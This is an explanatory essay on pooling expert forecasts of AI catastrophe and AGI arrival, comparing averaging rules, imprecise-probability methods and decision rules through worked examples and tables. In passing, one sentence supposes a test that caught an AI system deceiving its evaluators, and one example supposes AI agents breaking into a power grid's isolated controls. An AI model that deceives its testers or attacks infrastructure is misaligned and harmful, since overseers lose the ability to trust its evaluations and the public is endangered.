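Combining estimates works only if the compiler chooses the sources and the averaging rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, a campaigner can accurately describe the answers to the survey's first extinction question as 16% or as 5%, depending on the averaging rule. The compiler also has to make clear which event the estimates cover. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the mean estimate on Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which AI contributed about three percentage points. Quoting the full 5% as the risk from AI would overstate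 that risk by about two-thirds.

Some decisions also require a single probability. Suppose a safety measure costs *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that does harm *H*. If the government cares only about expected cost, the measure is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above:

*C* / (*r* × *H*)

If the measure costs $50 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of harm valued at $100 trillion, it is worth funding only if the risk is above 0.5%. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and would reject the measure, while the median concerned participant put it at 20% and would fund it. The government has to choose even if it doesn't combine the estimates, because rejecting the measure means acting as if the risk were below 0.5%.

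At that price, the averaging rule doesn't matter, since the two camps' mean of 10% and their geometric mean of 1.7% are both above the threshold. If the measure cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and paying would be justified under the mean but not under the geometric mean. The government would then also have to defend its choice of rule.

*The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for the faster growth AI might bring. The answer is a limit, which must be compared with an estimate of the actual probability. Precision matters little when everyone's estimate is on the same side of the limit. One participant on the sceptical side of the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

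## When is it better not to combine the estimates?

When estimates fall on both sides of the level that would justify a precaution, the choice of averaging rule can determine the decision. Some specialists in expert judgment would rather keep such estimates separate. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* (Keith, 1996) addresses the question, as does *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a 2014 review by Granger Morgan, who has questioned climate and energy experts for some 20 years. Keith and Morgan both worked on a 2009 report for the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), which cites Keith's paper in advising that, when experts hold different views, it is often best to work out what each view implies for the decision instead of combining them first.

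### Different numbers or different theories

In his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan generally prefers to show the range of expert judgment. He warns that if experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. The decision to combine estimates therefore depends on whether the experts disagree about the size of a quantity or about how the world works.

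Suppose two forecasters expect AI to automate coding once the length of tasks it can complete has doubled ten more times. One measures a doubling time of four months and the other five, so their dates are 40 and 50 months away, and 45 months is a sensible compromise. A third forecaster thinks that no number of doublings will be enough without a new kind of AI, which she expects in 25 years. The average of all three dates is almost 11 years away, which fits neither theory.

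Counting experts doesn't show which theory is right. The CCSP report points out that a single outlier may be correct and everyone else wrong. Organizers of these studies also try to include every major school of thought rather than a representative sample, so the number of people on each side depends partly on whom they invite. If one school puts a risk at 1% and another puts it at 40%, the mean estimate of a panel with five people from each is 20.5%. With eight from the first school and two from the second, the mean is 8.8%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

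The CCSP report also suggests checking how much the experts' distributions overlap. If they overlap a lot, the choice of weights and averaging rule makes little difference. If they hardly overlap because the experts belong to opposed schools, the analyst should work through the decision separately for each school. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, gives similar advice about experts whose judgments differed considerably.

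By this check, it is reasonable to combine the estimates of the five invented forecasters, A to E. A's interquartile range ends in 2036 and E's begins in 2050, but the ranges of B, C and D cover the years between. R and S fail the check because each is nearly certain of a single date, and their dates are 20 years apart.

Morgan says one should "definitely not" combine experts' distributions that will go into a non-linear model, in which the output doesn't change in proportion to the input. Suppose one expert expects the computing power used for AI to double every year, and another expects it to double every five years. Over ten years, it would grow 1,024-fold under the first forecast and 4-fold under the second, an average of 514-fold. Averaging the doubling times instead gives three years, which implies only about 10-fold growth.

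His rule is too strict for a linear pool of a single input. The pool keeps both doubling times as separate possibilities, so a model that uses it still gives an average of 514-fold. The problem does arise when each expert supplies several inputs and the compiler pools each input separately, because this can combine one expert's answer on one input with another expert's answer on a different input.

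Morgan also doubts whether anyone has predictive expertise on some subjects, especially where individual and social behavior determines the outcome. When AGI arrives depends partly on investment and regulation, so this doubt applies to estimates of the date, and reporting those estimates separately doesn't make them more reliable.

### Readers may average the figures themselves

The main reply to Keith and Morgan is that people who need one number will produce one anyway. Morgan quotes the climate scientist Stephen Schneider on this point in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. Schneider had urged the developers of a set of emissions scenarios to give probabilities. He wrote in 2001 that without probabilities, policy analysts would have to "work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves". The developers declined and expressed no preference among the scenarios.

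Readers are likely to combine the estimates less well than a careful compiler would. Someone who averages the five dates that 80,000 Hours lists for a 25% chance of AGI gets 2032. That average mixes at least two definitions of AGI and forecasts made up to three years apart, and it treats overlapping groups as independent.

Combining estimates also helps when they feed into a larger model. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on estimating how long patients live, notes that such a model often needs a single distribution as input, and that analysing each expert's estimate separately can leave decision-makers with too many scenarios. For example, five experts and three versions of a model give 15 sets of results.

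Scenarios without probabilities can also mislead through their detail. Morgan argues that detail makes a story seem more likely and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. Sarma and colleagues want planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. If planners do this, a vivid account of AGI in 2028 could influence a plan more than its probability justifies.

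But these are reasons to publish the separate estimates alongside a combined figure. A compiler who prints both can warn readers against averaging answers to different questions, and planners can still see which estimates would change their decision.

### Using a set of probabilities

Imprecise probability is a formal method that represents a group's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of one number. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, one person thinks a proposition is 20% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely, and their collective opinion is the whole interval from 20% to 40%.

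A compiler can keep each person's full distribution in the set, not just the lowest and highest probabilities. For example, L and M both gave extinction a 10% chance but disagreed about the cause. In their set, extinction stays at exactly 10%, while the probability of each cause ranges from 1% to 9%.

The compiler updates the set on new evidence by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. After the test that found deception, J put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and K put it at 10%, so their set runs from 10% to 50%. The result is the same whether the compiler forms the set before or after the test, which isn't generally true of a linear pool.

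New evidence can widen the set of estimates instead of narrowing it. Suppose two people give a catastrophe 1% and 40%, and then see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 9% and 87%, so the gap grows from 39 percentage points to 78. Only overwhelming evidence, or evidence that they interpret differently, would bring them together, and no evidence would move someone who started at exactly zero.

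The CCSP report advises against asking one person for a range of probabilities, since a single probability already expresses that person's uncertainty. It makes an exception for cases such as two experts who both say 30% when only one knows the subject well. A range could then show how much new information might change each expert's answer. The advice doesn't rule out a set built from several people's estimates, because its lowest and highest values are probabilities that people actually hold.

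A decision-maker with a set of probabilities can reject an option if another option does better under every probability in the set. If several options remain, a cautious rule is to choose the one whose worst expected result is least bad. Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option's expected result is than the best option's under the same probability.

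The usual objection is that a wide range may not help anyone choose what to do. Published estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI run from effectively zero to 99%, and almost any costly precaution is worthwhile at one end and wasteful at the other. Adding another forecaster can never narrow the range, so including everyone makes the problem worse. The cautious rule always gives an answer, but one alarming estimate among a hundred can determine that answer.

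### One decision, reported in three ways

Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on backup controls for its power grid. Without them, an AI-driven attack in the next ten years would cost $100 billion, and with them it would cost nothing. One engineer puts the chance of an attack at 1% and another puts it at 40%. The controls are worth buying if the chance is above 10%, so the government should buy them if the second engineer is right but not if the first is.

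If the government receives only a pooled figure, its choice depends on the averaging rule. The mean gives 20.5%, which makes the expected cost of doing nothing $20.5 billion and justifies the controls. The geometric mean of odds gives 7.6%, which doesn't justify them.

A set containing both estimates rules out neither option. The cautious rule favors the controls, because they cost $10 billion under either estimate, while doing nothing has an expected cost of $40 billion under the higher one. The regret rule also favors them, because building them unnecessarily wastes at most $9 billion, while wrongly doing nothing has an expected extra cost of $30 billion.

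A separate report would also explain why the engineers disagree. Suppose they have the same view of the attackers but disagree about whether AI agents can get from office computers into the grid's isolated control systems. An independent team could test this within a year for $1 billion. If the test shows for certain which engineer is right, and no attack happens in the meantime, the government has a third option, which is to pay for the test and wait for the result before deciding.

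| Option | Expected cost if 1% is right | Expected cost if 40% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| Build now | $10 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Test, then decide | $2 billion | $11 billion | $1 billion |

Either engineer, if certain of being right, would consider the test a waste of $1 billion. But if the government thinks the higher estimate has probability *w* of being right, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 1 + 39*w* for doing nothing, 10 for building now, and 2 + 9*w* for testing. Testing has the lowest expected cost for any *w* between about 3% and 89%, so the government doesn't need to decide exactly how much to trust each engineer.

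Waiting for the test may itself be risky. If the higher estimate implies a 4% chance of an attack during that year, the upper limit for *w* falls from 89% to just over 60%. With equal trust in the two engineers, testing is still the best choice. The regret rule also favors the test when there is no risk in waiting, but the cautious rule still favors building now, at $10 billion compared with $11 billion for the test.

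Nobody would have thought to run a test from the 20.5% alone, because the figure would be the same whether the engineers disagreed or both believed it. Sarma and colleagues similarly want forecasting research to show whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. They observe that colleagues with similar training often disagree sharply about timelines and risk, even with the same data. They also recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a review of a plan. For example, planners who assume that AGI is far off should reconsider if AI becomes able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

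### Side-by-side reports in practice

The review by 80,000 Hours is a good example of reporting estimates side by side. Its table gives each group's date, definition, strengths and weaknesses, so readers can judge how far to trust each one.

The table still leaves out some disagreement, because each row combines many people's answers. The row for AI researchers gives a single year, about 2032, although some gave dates within a few years and others centuries away. The table's Metaculus figure is also out of date. It is from January 2025, and the main text has one from February 2026.

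LEAP's reports give percentiles across the experts' answers as well as the pooled distribution, which adds some of what such a table leaves out. The percentiles show how much the experts disagree, but they don't explain why.

Even accurate group medians can mislead, as a dispute over another LEAP survey shows. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported when three groups expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting.

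Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many respondents who gave early dates for AI passing the ForecastBench test thought that passing would mean little. The test compares AI systems' results with those of superforecasters in 2024, who answered different questions, and adjusts for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where access to data gives AI an advantage. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck.

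Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by professional superforecasters and would lose business if clients thought AI could replace them. It doesn't dispute the medians, and the blog post did mention that people disagree about what the achievement would mean. Its complaint about the word "bullish" is fair, since someone can expect AI to pass a test early because the test is easy. But not all the superforecasters thought it was easy, and one wrote that the last improvements would be "brutally hard" for AI. Readers would have learned more from a short summary of the reasons on each side than from either the word "bullish" or a denial of it.

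### A model report

The example below uses estimates that 80,000 Hours collected for the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving. Only three of the five groups used the same definition, so the combined figure leaves out the other two.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | One AI system passes Metaculus's four-part test, which includes a robotics task but no long projects |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | 2029 |
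| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 |
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 |
| Left out of the average | Company leaders, January 2025: 2026 (unclear definition); AI researchers, 2023: about 2032 (machines can do every task) |
| Independent sources | Three groups, worth about two if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess |
| Rule and weights | Linear pool, equal weights, no correction for elapsed time |
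| Combined result | 2031 |

The linear pool uses straight lines to estimate probabilities for the years between the published points. Metaculus users gave 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, and Samotsvety gave 28% by 2030, with a median of 2043 on Epoch AI's fitted curve. The superforecasters' record has only one point, so their line starts from zero in 2022. That is a rough assumption, but even if they had given AGI no chance before 2033, the pooled probability would still have reached 25% by 2032.

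The next table shows how much the result depends on the rule, the weights and each source.

| Calculation | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups, equal weights | 2031 | 2035 |
| Without Metaculus | 2035 | 2038 |
| Without Samotsvety | 2031 | 2038 |
| Without the superforecasters | 2029 | 2029 |
| Half of the weight to the superforecasters | 2032 | 2038 |
| Weights halved for every two years of age | 2030 | 2032 |

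Giving the superforecasters half the weight makes sense if Metaculus and Samotsvety share most of their evidence. Giving old forecasts less weight would instead reduce the superforecasters' share, because their estimate is the oldest. With the linear pool, these two adjustments move the result by only about a year in either direction.

A fair headline would be "2029 according to two groups that follow AI closely, 2047 according to superforecasters asked in 2022, and about 2031 with equal weights". The 18-year gap may come partly from the dates of the forecasts, so it isn't clear evidence of two schools of thought that shouldn't be combined. The superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT, and Samotsvety moved its own forecast considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. Asking the same 33 superforecasters again would show how much of the gap comes from when they answered and how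 much from a different view of AI.
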